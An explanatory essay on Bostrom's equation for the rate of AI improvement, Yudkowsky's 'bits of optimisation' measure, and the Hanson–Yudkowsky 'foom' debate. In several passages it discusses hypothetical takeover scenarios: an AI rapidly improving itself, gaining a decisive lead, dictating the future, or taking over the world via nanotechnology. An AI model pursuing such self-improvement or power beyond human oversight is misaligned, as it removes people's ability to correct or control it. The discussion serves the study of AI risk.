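# Optimisation power in Bostrom's account of how fast AI could improve

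## What Bostrom's equation says

Optimisation power is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the effort that goes into making an intelligent system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. It comes from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom's book about machines that would far outdo people in almost every kind of thinking. The fourth chapter deals with how fast a machine could get from roughly human ability to that level, and it turns on one equation (p. 65):

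> Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate of change in intelligence is how much more capable the system becomes per month or year. A rather stupid machine that is improving quickly has a higher rate than a brilliant one that has stopped improving, whose rate is zero.

Bostrom describes optimisation power as "quality-weighted design effort". It increases with both the number of engineers and their skill, so ten very good engineers may supply more of it than a hundred poor ones. The effort can come from people or from the machine itself, if the machine can work on its own design.

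Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, or the effort needed per unit of gain. Bostrom first described a system's "responsiveness", meaning how much it improves for a given amount of effort, and then defined recalcitrance as the inverse.

In symbols, the equation is dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence and t is time. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) describes O as the effort of improving the system's intelligence and R as the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, similarly describes O as effort and R as how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort.

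Bostrom called the equation "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to quantify its terms (p. 65), but he still thought it useful. It implies that intelligence will rise quickly if a great deal of skilled effort goes into a system that is not too hard to improve, or if a modest effort goes into one that is very easy to improve. Anyone who knew both the effort going into a system and its rate of improvement could also calculate its recalcitrance by dividing the effort by the rate.

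### Three speeds of takeoff

Bostrom used the equation to address how long it would take to go from human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far above it, a transition he called "takeoff" (p. 63). Takeoff begins when a machine reaches the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult in a developed country with the usual information sources and technology available. He fixed this baseline at its 2014 level so that later improvements in people would not move it. The machine then passes the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and takeoff is complete when it is vastly above that level.

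When takeoff will start is a separate question from how fast it will be. Someone could believe that human-level machines are a century away and still expect the step from there to superintelligence to take a couple of days.

Bostrom sorted the possibilities by how long the climb lasts (pp. 63–65):

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments could try one policy after another, train new experts and negotiate treaties. Most preparations from before the takeoff would be obsolete by the time anyone needed them, because better ones would have turned up along the way.
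- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could turn existing institutions and systems to the problem, but would have no time to develop and deploy new ones. Bostrom expected political and economic turbulence here, with groups jockeying for position while the change was under way.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," Bostrom wrote. At the slower end of the range somebody might manage a simple act on the order of opening the nuclear suitcase, but anything more elaborate would have to be in place beforehand.

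(A takeoff of several weeks falls into the gap between fast and moderate. In the following chapter Bostrom counted it as fast.)

Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, though a slow one remained possible (p. 77). He granted that a slow takeoff looked like the natural guess, since the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia, the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and nothing in history resembles a transformation of the world in an afternoon. His argument uses the equation to split the question of how long takeoff would last into two: how much effort goes into improving the AI, and how difficult it is to improve.

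The speed of takeoff matters for catastrophic risk because a short takeoff leaves people little time to notice and respond when something goes wrong. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a more recent version of this worry, that by default the world will have no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". A short takeoff could also put one project so far ahead of the rest that whoever controlled it, or the machine itself, could dictate the future to everyone else.

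How far ahead the leading project gets depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual lead of one project over another. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and satellite launch, Bostrom estimated that the leading country was between about one month and sixty months ahead of its nearest follower (p. 80). A fast takeoff would be shorter than such a lead, so the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. A slow takeoff would last much longer, so several projects would probably be going through it at once.

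The moderate case could go either way, and Bostrom gave an example of how a modest lead might decide the matter (p. 82). Suppose that takeoff lasts a year and that one project starts six months before its rival. Suppose also that each project takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which the machine supplies most of the effort that improves it, and three more to finish. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the rival, which started in month six, does not reach crossover until month fifteen. A six-month lead was unremarkable by the standards of the Cold War, but here it means that the leader has a superintelligence while the rival's system still depends mainly on its engineers.

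### The equation with numbers in it

Suppose ten engineers of ordinary ability take a year to improve an AI system by a certain amount, and the next improvement of the same size takes a hundred such engineers a year. Recalcitrance has then risen tenfold, from ten engineer-years per improvement to a hundred.

The system improved by one step in each of the two years because the project hired enough engineers to offset a tenfold increase in difficulty. With its original ten engineers, the project would have taken ten years to make the second step. An observer who looked only at the system's steady progress might not realise that the work had become harder.

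| Engineers at work | Engineer-years needed per step | Steps gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 400 | 100 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

The number of engineers is enough to measure optimisation power here only because the engineers are all equally good. If a new programming tool let each of them do the work of two, a hundred engineers would supply the optimisation power of two hundred. At a recalcitrance of a hundred engineer-years per step, the project would then gain two steps a year without hiring anyone.

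Bostrom gave some weight to the point that a fast takeoff does not need low recalcitrance (p. 73). It can happen while the work gets harder, provided that effort grows faster than difficulty. In the row with 400 engineers, for example, each step is ten times as hard as at the outset, but progress is four times as fast.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The equation gives how fast an AI is improving at one moment. How long a takeoff lasts depends on how that speed changes afterwards, and three patterns come up often in the debate over Bostrom's model.

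Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. A quantity that starts at 10 and gains 10 a year goes 10, 20, 30, 40, 50.

A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor in every period of equal length. If it starts at 10 and doubles every two years, it reaches 20 in year two, 40 in year four and 80 in year six. Its speed of growth is proportional to its size.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than growth proportional to a quantity's size. For example, a quantity might start at 10 and reach 20 after four years, 40 after six, 80 after seven and 160 after seven and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times (4 years, 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on) never add up to more than eight years, so the formula reaches infinity at the end of year eight. No real machine could do that, and Bostrom expected this kind of growth to stop as the system approached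 the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner (p. 76).

The easiest way to tell the patterns apart is by doubling time, which is simply the time a quantity takes to double. It lengthens in linear growth, stays constant in exponential growth and shortens in hyperbolic growth:

| | From 10 to 20 | From 20 to 40 | From 40 to 80 | From 80 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 15 years |
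| Exponential | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Hyperbolic | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year | ½ year | 7½ years |

The hyperbolic series is the slowest of the three at first. After four years it is at 20, while the exponential series is at 40 and the linear series is at 50, but the hyperbolic series is the first to reach 160. So slow early growth is poor evidence about which curve a process is following.

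Bostrom guessed that people's combined efforts to run organisations and networks better raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year (p. 67). At 2 per cent, capacity would double in about 35 years, because the doubling time for small, constant growth rates is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. By contrast, he thought a machine improving itself at electronic speed might, in some scenarios, double its capability in seconds (p. 74).

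The three speeds of takeoff correspond to different doubling times. If takeoff required a thousandfold gain (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic) and growth were exponential, it would take about ten doublings. Takeoff would then last about 350 years with a doubling time of 35 years (slow), a little over three years with a doubling time of four months (moderate), and about ten hours with a doubling time of one hour (fast).

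METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days from 2023 on. The shorter recent doubling time is evidence against one steady exponential, but it does not establish hyperbolic growth, since a single change of pace around 2023 or 2024 could produce much the same figures. Task length also differs from intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and nobody has shown that the two grow at the same rate.

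### Two meanings of "optimisation power"

In Bostrom's equation, optimisation power is an input to a process. Before Bostrom's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whom Bostrom cites repeatedly in the same chapter, had used the phrase for a property of results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measured it by how improbable it would be for chance alone to produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, expressed in bits.

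Two burglars each open a safe that has a million possible combinations. One tries them in turn for a month. The other has bribed the owner's secretary for the right number and opens the safe in five seconds. By the outcome measure, what they did at the dial is equal, because each hit a target that a random try would hit one time in a million, but the first burglar put in far more effort there. The two measures also differ when a team of engineers works for a year and improves nothing, because the team has put in a great deal of effort without producing an improbable result.

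Bostrom's equation gives wrong answers if optimisation power is measured by results, because difficulty is then counted twice. It limits the results and also raises the recalcitrance by which they are divided. In the engineering example, ten engineers produced one improvement in the first year and a hundred produced an equal improvement in the second. If optimisation power is measured by effort, it rises tenfold along with recalcitrance, and the equation correctly gives the same progress in both years. Measured by results, optimisation power stays the same while recalcitrance rises tenfold, so the equation gives only a tenth of the progress that actually occurred in the second year.

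Readers have confused optimisation power with effort from early on. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggested that a search able to find the highest of many peaks should count as more powerful than one that only climbs a single hill, even if the points they reach are equally rare. Yudkowsky replied that this was "trying to measure how much effort something takes", and that he was measuring something else. Another commenter wrote, after rereading the essay, that they had been "thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years".

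Bostrom's *Superintelligence* led to further confusion about the term "optimisation power". In October 2014, a reader who wanted a mathematical definition looked up the term in the book's index, then read Yudkowsky's essay, and posted a question titled *What is optimization power, formally?* The reader complained that the essay didn't help identify the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky's quantity was never meant for that, because it grades an outcome regardless of how long the outcome took. "Bits of optimisation" is a safer name for it, which leaves "optimisation power" for the effort in Bostrom's numerator.

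## 1965 to 2008: optimisation measured by its results

The argument that machines might improve themselves is much older than any proposal for measuring the improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought this machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how later ones would work because he expected ultraintelligent machines to design them all.

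The argument doesn't specify how much better each machine is at design than the one before it. Each machine might be twice as good, or better by one part in a thousand, and those two cases lead to very different futures. (Yudkowsky later treated this as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.) In 2008 he wanted something more basic, a scale for how well any process, with or without a mind behind it, has hit its target.

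### Bits of optimisation, step by step

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) begins with a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do run would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Some would be faster or safer, but the Corolla's designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that work as well as it does. Yudkowsky wanted to measure how small that fraction is.

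The calculation has four steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, according to the preferences of whatever is doing the optimising. Only the order matters here, and the size of the gaps plays no part.
2. Choose a measure, which is a rule that gives each outcome a size. If the number of outcomes is finite, the simplest rule is to count each of them as one.
3. Add up the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and divide by the total for all outcomes.
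4. Take the base-two logarithm of that fraction and put a minus sign in front of it.

> Bits of optimisation = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes and someone achieves the second best. Two of the eight, the best and the one achieved, are at least that good, so the fraction is a quarter and the score is 2 bits.

| Outcome achieved | At least as good | Fraction | Bits |
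|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Fourth best | 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worst | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

An outcome so good that only one in a million would match it scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits.

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Measuring Optimization Power* that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If somebody hits a one-in-four target and, independently, a one-in-eight target, the chance of doing both by luck is one in 32, and the scores of 2 and 3 bits add up to 5 bits.

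The score can also be read as a measure of how surprising an outcome this good would be if nothing were optimising for it. Yudkowsky wanted highly optimised results to count as evidence of an optimiser, just as an improbable run of wins is evidence of a skilled player. One reader objected that the inference also depends on how likely an optimiser would be to produce the result. If every optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though luck alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. That seems right, so you can't tell from the score alone whether anything was optimising.

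The ranking in step 1 is difficult because a system's preferences have to be inferred. If you flip a coin thirty times, the string you get had less than one chance in a billion of coming up, yet you could claim afterwards that something wanted exactly that string. The economist Robin Hanson observed, in the comments under *Optimization*, that without some limit on the preferences you are willing to consider, you could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. Yudkowsky answered that a guess about preferences has to predict outcomes in advance. Guessing that something wanted this string doesn't help you predict the next thirty flips, but guessing that a system wants to win at chess lets you predict how its next game will end, even if you can't predict a single move.

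Some systems have no consistent ranking. In biology, for example, one gene variant can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Yudkowsky accepted that his measure doesn't apply to a system in such a cycle. He also accepted that nobody could compute exact scores for most real problems, and offered the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Intelligence as optimisation per unit of resources

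To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky proposed dividing bits of optimisation by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had once suggested to him that a machine's intelligence might be measured by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should think of lines of code as lines spent rather than lines produced. Yudkowsky saw memory and processing power as resources spent too, so he put them in the denominator.

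Evolution then counts as powerful but unintelligent. It produced the butterfly, which human engineers still couldn't build in 2008, so its results score an enormous number of bits. But it took 3.85 billion years and, by Yudkowsky's figure, some 10⁴⁴ experiments. He argued that human engineers with as much time and as many experiments would make things overwhelmingly superior to anything in biology.

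His full definition of intelligence was "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes systems that do only one thing very well, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, later adopted a similar working definition, "optimization power divided by resources used", while conceding that it was imprecise.

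Others had come close to the same idea. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, includes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's definition of intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter's own definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Yudkowsky wanted a definition that included both Kurzweil's efficient use of resources and Legg and Hutter's range of environments.

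In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards over every environment a computer could simulate, and halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in K, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it fails at everything except chess, and a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K in general.

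Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of the formula. They wrote that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence was "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if limits are unavoidable, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they aren't, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines built on it are intelligent merely because they use a lot of computation. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, and argued that we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

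If brain tissue is the resource, Yudkowsky's ratio makes the rat hundreds of times more intelligent than the person, which is a real problem for the ratio. Evolution is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter than it first appears. Their measure doesn't penalise thinking, but it does penalise trial and error, since an agent that learns slowly from experience collects less reward. Evolution learns only by running real trials, so it would probably score badly even without dividing by resources. Legg and Hutter were also happy to study efficiency, meaning intelligence per unit of computation, but they didn't want to call that ratio intelligence.

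Researchers still disagree about how to define intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviewed six candidate definitions, including reward optimisation and learning efficiency, and found none that researchers widely agree on. Chen preferred a seventh, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

### Objections and replies

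Readers criticised the measure as soon as Yudkowsky posted it. One commented under *Optimization* that if you ignore time and resources, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best. Exhaustive search always finds the top outcome eventually, so a program with no cleverness gets the highest possible score.

The fullest argument over this took place in 2012, under the researcher Stuart Armstrong's post *How to measure optimisation power*. A defender of the measure replied that it scores what a system achieves. Suppose someone will smash an AI in a year unless it has produced something by then. If the AI spends the year on an exhaustive search that needs a century, it achieves nothing and scores zero. The critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get one score and ten years another, so the measure was not well defined.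 The defender said it was well defined provided that you score a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than an algorithm in the abstract. The critic eventually agreed that this objection was largely ineffectual. However, scoring whole systems means that two systems running identical code can get very different scores if one has a faster computer.

The score also depends on how many bad outcomes you list. A shopper who picks the cheapest of eight kettles scores 3 bits. If the shop adds 1,016 more expensive kettles to its catalogue, the same choice scores 10 bits, even though it is no harder when the catalogue is sorted by price.

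Measuring optimisation by its results can even rank problems in the wrong order of difficulty. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) compared two tasks, each requiring a program to print ten million ones and zeros. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. Only two strings qualify (one starting with 1, the other with 0), so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this program takes serious work to write and a beginner could write the first in a few lines.

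Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string looks easy only because a person sees the pattern at once. For a searcher that could only submit random strings and be told "yes" or "no", it would be the harder of the two to find. He thought that people's sense of how impressive something is mixes several things together, and that bits of optimisation were the simpler quantity underneath. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it implies that bits do not measure how hard a problem is for engineers, or for anyone else who searches more cleverly than at random.

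The problem gets worse when there are too many outcomes to count. Suppose you want to cut the largest square you can from a cloth, with sides anywhere from 0 to 10 centimetres, and you manage 9. If you measure the possibilities by the length of the side, a tenth of them are at least as good, and you score 3.3 bits. If you measure them by area, 19 per cent are at least as good (everything from 81 to 100 square centimetres), and you score 2.4. Nothing about the task makes either measure the right one. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar weakness, because the length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, and they admitted that changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher.

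In his best-known question, posted under *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve things that would otherwise be unlikely. One reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed instead of designing one. Yudkowsky replied that the question was premature, since he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits in a single domain, and that the next step would be to take resources into account.

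A rich person's money would then go in the denominator, but people don't spend every advantage they have. Another reader noted that someone with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet might build a motor vehicle, while the same person on a desert island might manage a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed that it takes a whole economy and a history of science to produce a nuclear power plant. This was partly why he spoke of optimisation *processes*, which may include many people, living and dead. The score applies to the whole process, with no rule for dividing the credit among its parts.

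Hanson also told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense". He proposed using the economists' production function instead, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs. You could then ask how much the output changes when you add a little more of one input and hold the others fixed.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and gave an example that counted against his own proposal. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations. But an 80-bit outcome is 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as rare as a 40-bit one, and the second mind achieved it with only twice the computation. He thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

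It is also unclear what to count as a resource. Computing operations are interchangeable, so you can add them up, but it is hard to say how many resources a writer uses by drawing on a thousand memories to produce one essay. Economists get round such problems by using market prices, but Yudkowsky objected that somebody has to set the prices, and a foolish market will set them badly. You can't infer the right prices from the system's own choices either. If a machine chooses two extra processors over one extra unit of memory, the memory may really be worth less than the processors, or the machine may be bad at using it.

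He retreated to a weaker claim. If two systems have the same resources and one does better, that one is more intelligent, and where the resources differ there may be no answer. This still puts human engineers above evolution, but it gives an order and no longer a number. He didn't accept that Hanson's approach solved the problem, since it also divides output by resources, only in small increments. (Nobody in the exchange produced a production function for a mind.)

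The hardest objection is about what would have happened without the optimiser. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong asked what exactly "a million random tries" was supposed to mean. The answer is obvious for a combination lock. For an AI acting on the world, you need the probabilities of everything that might have happened in its absence, and it is hard to define "absence". It could mean that the machine has been removed, that it is switched off, or that it is sending out random signals, which might do a lot of damage. The question is harder still for evolution, because natural selection can't be switched off.

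Alex Altair, a researcher who had worked on the measure since 2012, responded to a related objection in the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post by Matt MacDermott. A critic had argued that if the score measures surprise, someone who understood a system perfectly would never be surprised by it, so nothing would count as an optimiser. Altair replied that the score depends on how surprised you would be if you believed no optimiser was present, whatever you actually believe. That deals with the perfectly informed observer, but another commenter replied that working out the default probabilities is basically "the entire problem". Getting a taco takes more optimisation in a desert than in Berkeley, but to measure how much more, you already need to know how likely tacos are to turn up in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to tell you.

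### Later repairs

MacDermott took the default probabilities as given and examined a different defect. Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

The natural remedy is to use utilities, numbers that record how much better one outcome is than another. But utilities have no fixed zero or unit, so you can add 3 to every utility or multiply them all by 5 and still describe the same preferences. A measure of optimisation shouldn't change when you do this, and MacDermott noted that an earlier measure by Altair, based on how fast utility was rising, had this problem.

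One repair in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures every utility upwards from the worst outcome. It then asks what share of the utility you could have expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as yours. Say that three outcomes are equally likely by default, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and you achieve the best. The share is 10 out of 15, which gives 0.58 bits. Now add a fourth outcome to the list, with a utility of minus a million and no chance of happening. The score jumps to 1.58 bits, though nothing about the real situation has changed. (MacDermott described such an addition as driving the score down as far as you like. Worked through, the formula drifts back to the score that Yudkowsky's original measure gives. Either way, an impossible outcome shouldn't matter.)

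In another proposal, the researcher John Wentworth showed how to convert any utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximising expected utility becomes the same task as minimising the expected length of the outcome's description in a code matched to that distribution. Description lengths are measured in bits, but MacDermott worked out that one extra bit here is just one extra unit of utility, so doubling the scale used for the utilities doubles the bits.

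There is a general reason for these failures. If a measure always ranks actions by their expected utility, and gives a gamble the average score of its possible results, it is just expected utility with a chosen zero and unit. A measure that adds anything new must give up one of these two requirements. Altair preferred to do without utilities. He thought that only an agent choosing between gambles needs them, and that optimisation in general is just a system moving up an ordering, as natural selection does without weighing odds. If he is right, the defect that MacDermott set out to repair may not be a defect.

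Two papers from 2026 use related quantities for other purposes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats "optimizing power" as an adjustable setting. Its main example has four states, A to D, with D the most valuable. At a setting of 0, their probabilities don't change. At 1, probability moves from A and B to C and D, and at 10 only D is still gaining. But the paper also allows an optimiser that goes straight to the best state at any setting above zero, so one optimiser can have a much larger effect at 1 than another has at 10. Like Bostrom's optimisation power, the setting is an input, but the paper doesn't account for the work needed to raise it.

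*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures in bits how much you would need to know beforehand about what people really want in order to pick out a safe outcome. The rarer safe outcomes are, the more bits it takes. Yudkowsky uses the same logarithm, but to measure a success after it has happened.

### Why bits do not fit Bostrom's equation

The numerator of Bostrom's equation has to be effort per year. As the example of the two burglars showed, bits of optimisation don't measure effort or time. Dividing the bits by the time taken doesn't fix this, because the result can fall while effort stays constant. Suppose a project tests 1,000 random designs every day and keeps the best. After a day, its best design will typically be about one in a thousand, which is 10 bits. Reaching 20 bits takes about a million designs, or nearly three years, and reaching 30 takes about a billion,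 or more than 2,900 years.

The project's effort stays at 1,000 designs a day, but its bits per day fall from 10 on the first day to an average of about a hundredth of a bit over the next three years. Recalcitrance has risen, because each further bit takes twice as many tests as the one before. Using bits per day as Bostrom's numerator would wrongly imply that effort had fallen to a thousandth of its original level. If bits belong anywhere in the equation, they belong on the left-hand side, as a measure of how far the design has improved.

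For this project, the number of designs tested per day could serve as the numerator, because all tests are equally good. Bostrom gave no such unit for the quality-weighted effort of real engineers, and Benthall later complained about the omission.

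## 2008 to 2013: whether effort put back into AI compounds

Bits of optimisation measure one finished result, so they can't be used to predict how soon the next result will come or whether it will be better. Yudkowsky turned to the question of speed in 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson that was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed most about whether a single AI could go suddenly from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which they nicknamed "foom". Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

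### Slope, resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky wanted to explain why some searches for better designs go faster than others, whether the searcher is natural selection or a team of engineers. He broke the speed of a search into three parts:

- Optimisation slope is how good and how plentiful the improvements are within easy reach of the current design.
- Optimisation resources are what the searcher has to spend, such as computing power, trials or the members of a breeding population.
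- Optimisation efficiency is how much searching those resources buy, which depends on how the searcher itself works.

Farming, for example, added resources. It fed perhaps a hundred times as many people, so there were that many more brains to think of things, though no single brain worked any better. The first living cells mainly changed the slope, by opening up a huge range of new designs with specialised parts. Sex changed how natural selection itself worked, by letting it recombine genes from two parents.

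More resources don't always increase speed much. Yudkowsky guessed, without doing the mathematics, that evolution might speed up only with the logarithm of the population. A population of a million would then evolve only twice as fast as a population of a thousand.

### Improving the improver

For most of history, the process doing the improving has hardly changed. Natural selection produced increasingly complex animals, but apart from a few rare inventions such as sex, the animals didn't make natural selection work any better. People then built science and technology with brains much like those of the first farmers. Progress still sped up, because one discovery makes others possible, but Yudkowsky saw this as the accelerating output of a nearly constant optimiser.

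An AI that could do AI research would be different because it could use its results to improve itself. Suppose you ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, except that the AI's own memory uses the old method. If it finds a better one, it can install the new method and start on the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky explained the effect on growth with bonds. If a bond pays you $10 a year and you spend the interest, your total earnings go $10, $20, $30, which is linear growth. If you put the interest into more bonds, your earnings grow in proportion to what you already have, which is exponential growth. In general, he wrote, feedback of this kind changes the equation for progress:

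> y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y)

Here y is the progress made so far and t is time. In the first equation, progress depends only on how long a fixed optimiser has been at work, while in the second, the speed of progress depends on the progress already made. If f is linear, the second equation gives exponential growth, and if f is exponential, it gives growth that reaches infinity at a finite date.

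Yudkowsky's example of the exponential case was a world where computers double in speed every eighteen months and the researchers are themselves software running on those computers. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and all the doublings together take three years. If researchers running at 64 times the original speed went ten years of their own time without a new idea, only about eight weeks would pass in the outside world. Yudkowsky didn't think this would really happen, because physical limits would stop it. He also thought the example left out the most interesting part, smarter minds rather than faster ones.

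The feedback also has to repeat. If you buy one bond and spend the interest, your income goes up once and stays there. To test whether a process really feeds on itself, Yudkowsky imagined giving it a windfall. Researchers who ran on chips six doublings ahead of their own would immediately work 64 times as fast. But if you gave Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, they might double chip performance every seventeen months instead of every eighteen. (Hanson noted that Jed Harris, an expert on chips, seemed to disagree.)

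Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off very fast. It would improve at a pace people could follow only if diminishing returns offset the feedback almost exactly, which he thought very unlikely. He wouldn't use the equations to predict a real AI's path, because he expected bottlenecks, sudden insights and unexpected gains in hardware.

### Hanson's case

Hanson accepted that machines could speed up growth. Based on past jumps in the growth rate, he thought the next one might leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. But he doubted that one project could do this by itself and leave everybody else behind.

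Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve each other and to keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 he demonstrated the results to a thousand computer professionals. His team was years ahead of almost everyone and used its tools to improve its tools. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and Hanson saw no sign that the tools had ever made the team radically productive, even at making tools.

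Yudkowsky replied that a mouse helps a little with some of the work but never designs a better mouse. He added that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. This is a fair answer, but it makes the dispute depend on how strong the feedback is, which neither of them had measured.

Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, is a closer match for a self-improving AI. It worked by rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules, including the ones that did the rewriting. In the 1980s it became champion at the war game Traveller. It also made some improvements to itself, but then stopped finding new ones. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning the grasp of general principles that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat decided that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and went on to build Cyc, an enormous hand-written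 collection of common-sense facts. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible, while Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless.

On Lenat's view, AI improves mainly by accumulating knowledge, which firms can copy and sell to each other, while on Yudkowsky's, a few deep insights into how to build a mind could put one project far ahead. Hanson doubted that there were enough of these insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, but he estimated that an AI able to take over the world would need something like ten billion times the capacity of one person. That is about 33 doublings, and he assumed the AI would start out well below the capacity of one person. Yudkowsky thought that once an AI could keep improving itself, a gain of only a hundred to a million times would be enough for it to invent molecular nanotechnology, which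 could give it the rest of its power.

Hanson argued that progress in most technologies comes from thousands of small improvements by many people. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people there have organised themselves, but nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to let one developer build a city that suddenly outclasses all the others. Cities work well when people get a lot of details right, and he thought minds were similar.

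Small improvements also leak to competitors, especially when firms share standards and suppliers. Hanson thought machine intelligence would most likely come from copying human brains in software, and he found it hard to see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead. But a lead of less than a year could still be decisive if takeoff were short, and in Bostrom's later example a six-month lead was enough.

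Yudkowsky thought that improvements would mostly stay where they were made. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that one could hardly use anything another had learned. This described the field reasonably well at the time, but the argument weakens if developers settle on similar designs.

Hanson was also unimpressed by mathematical arguments from feedback. Many things in an economy speed each other up, he argued, and the result is usually just exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can make growth go to infinity, but "for a real foom that loop needs to be real strong".

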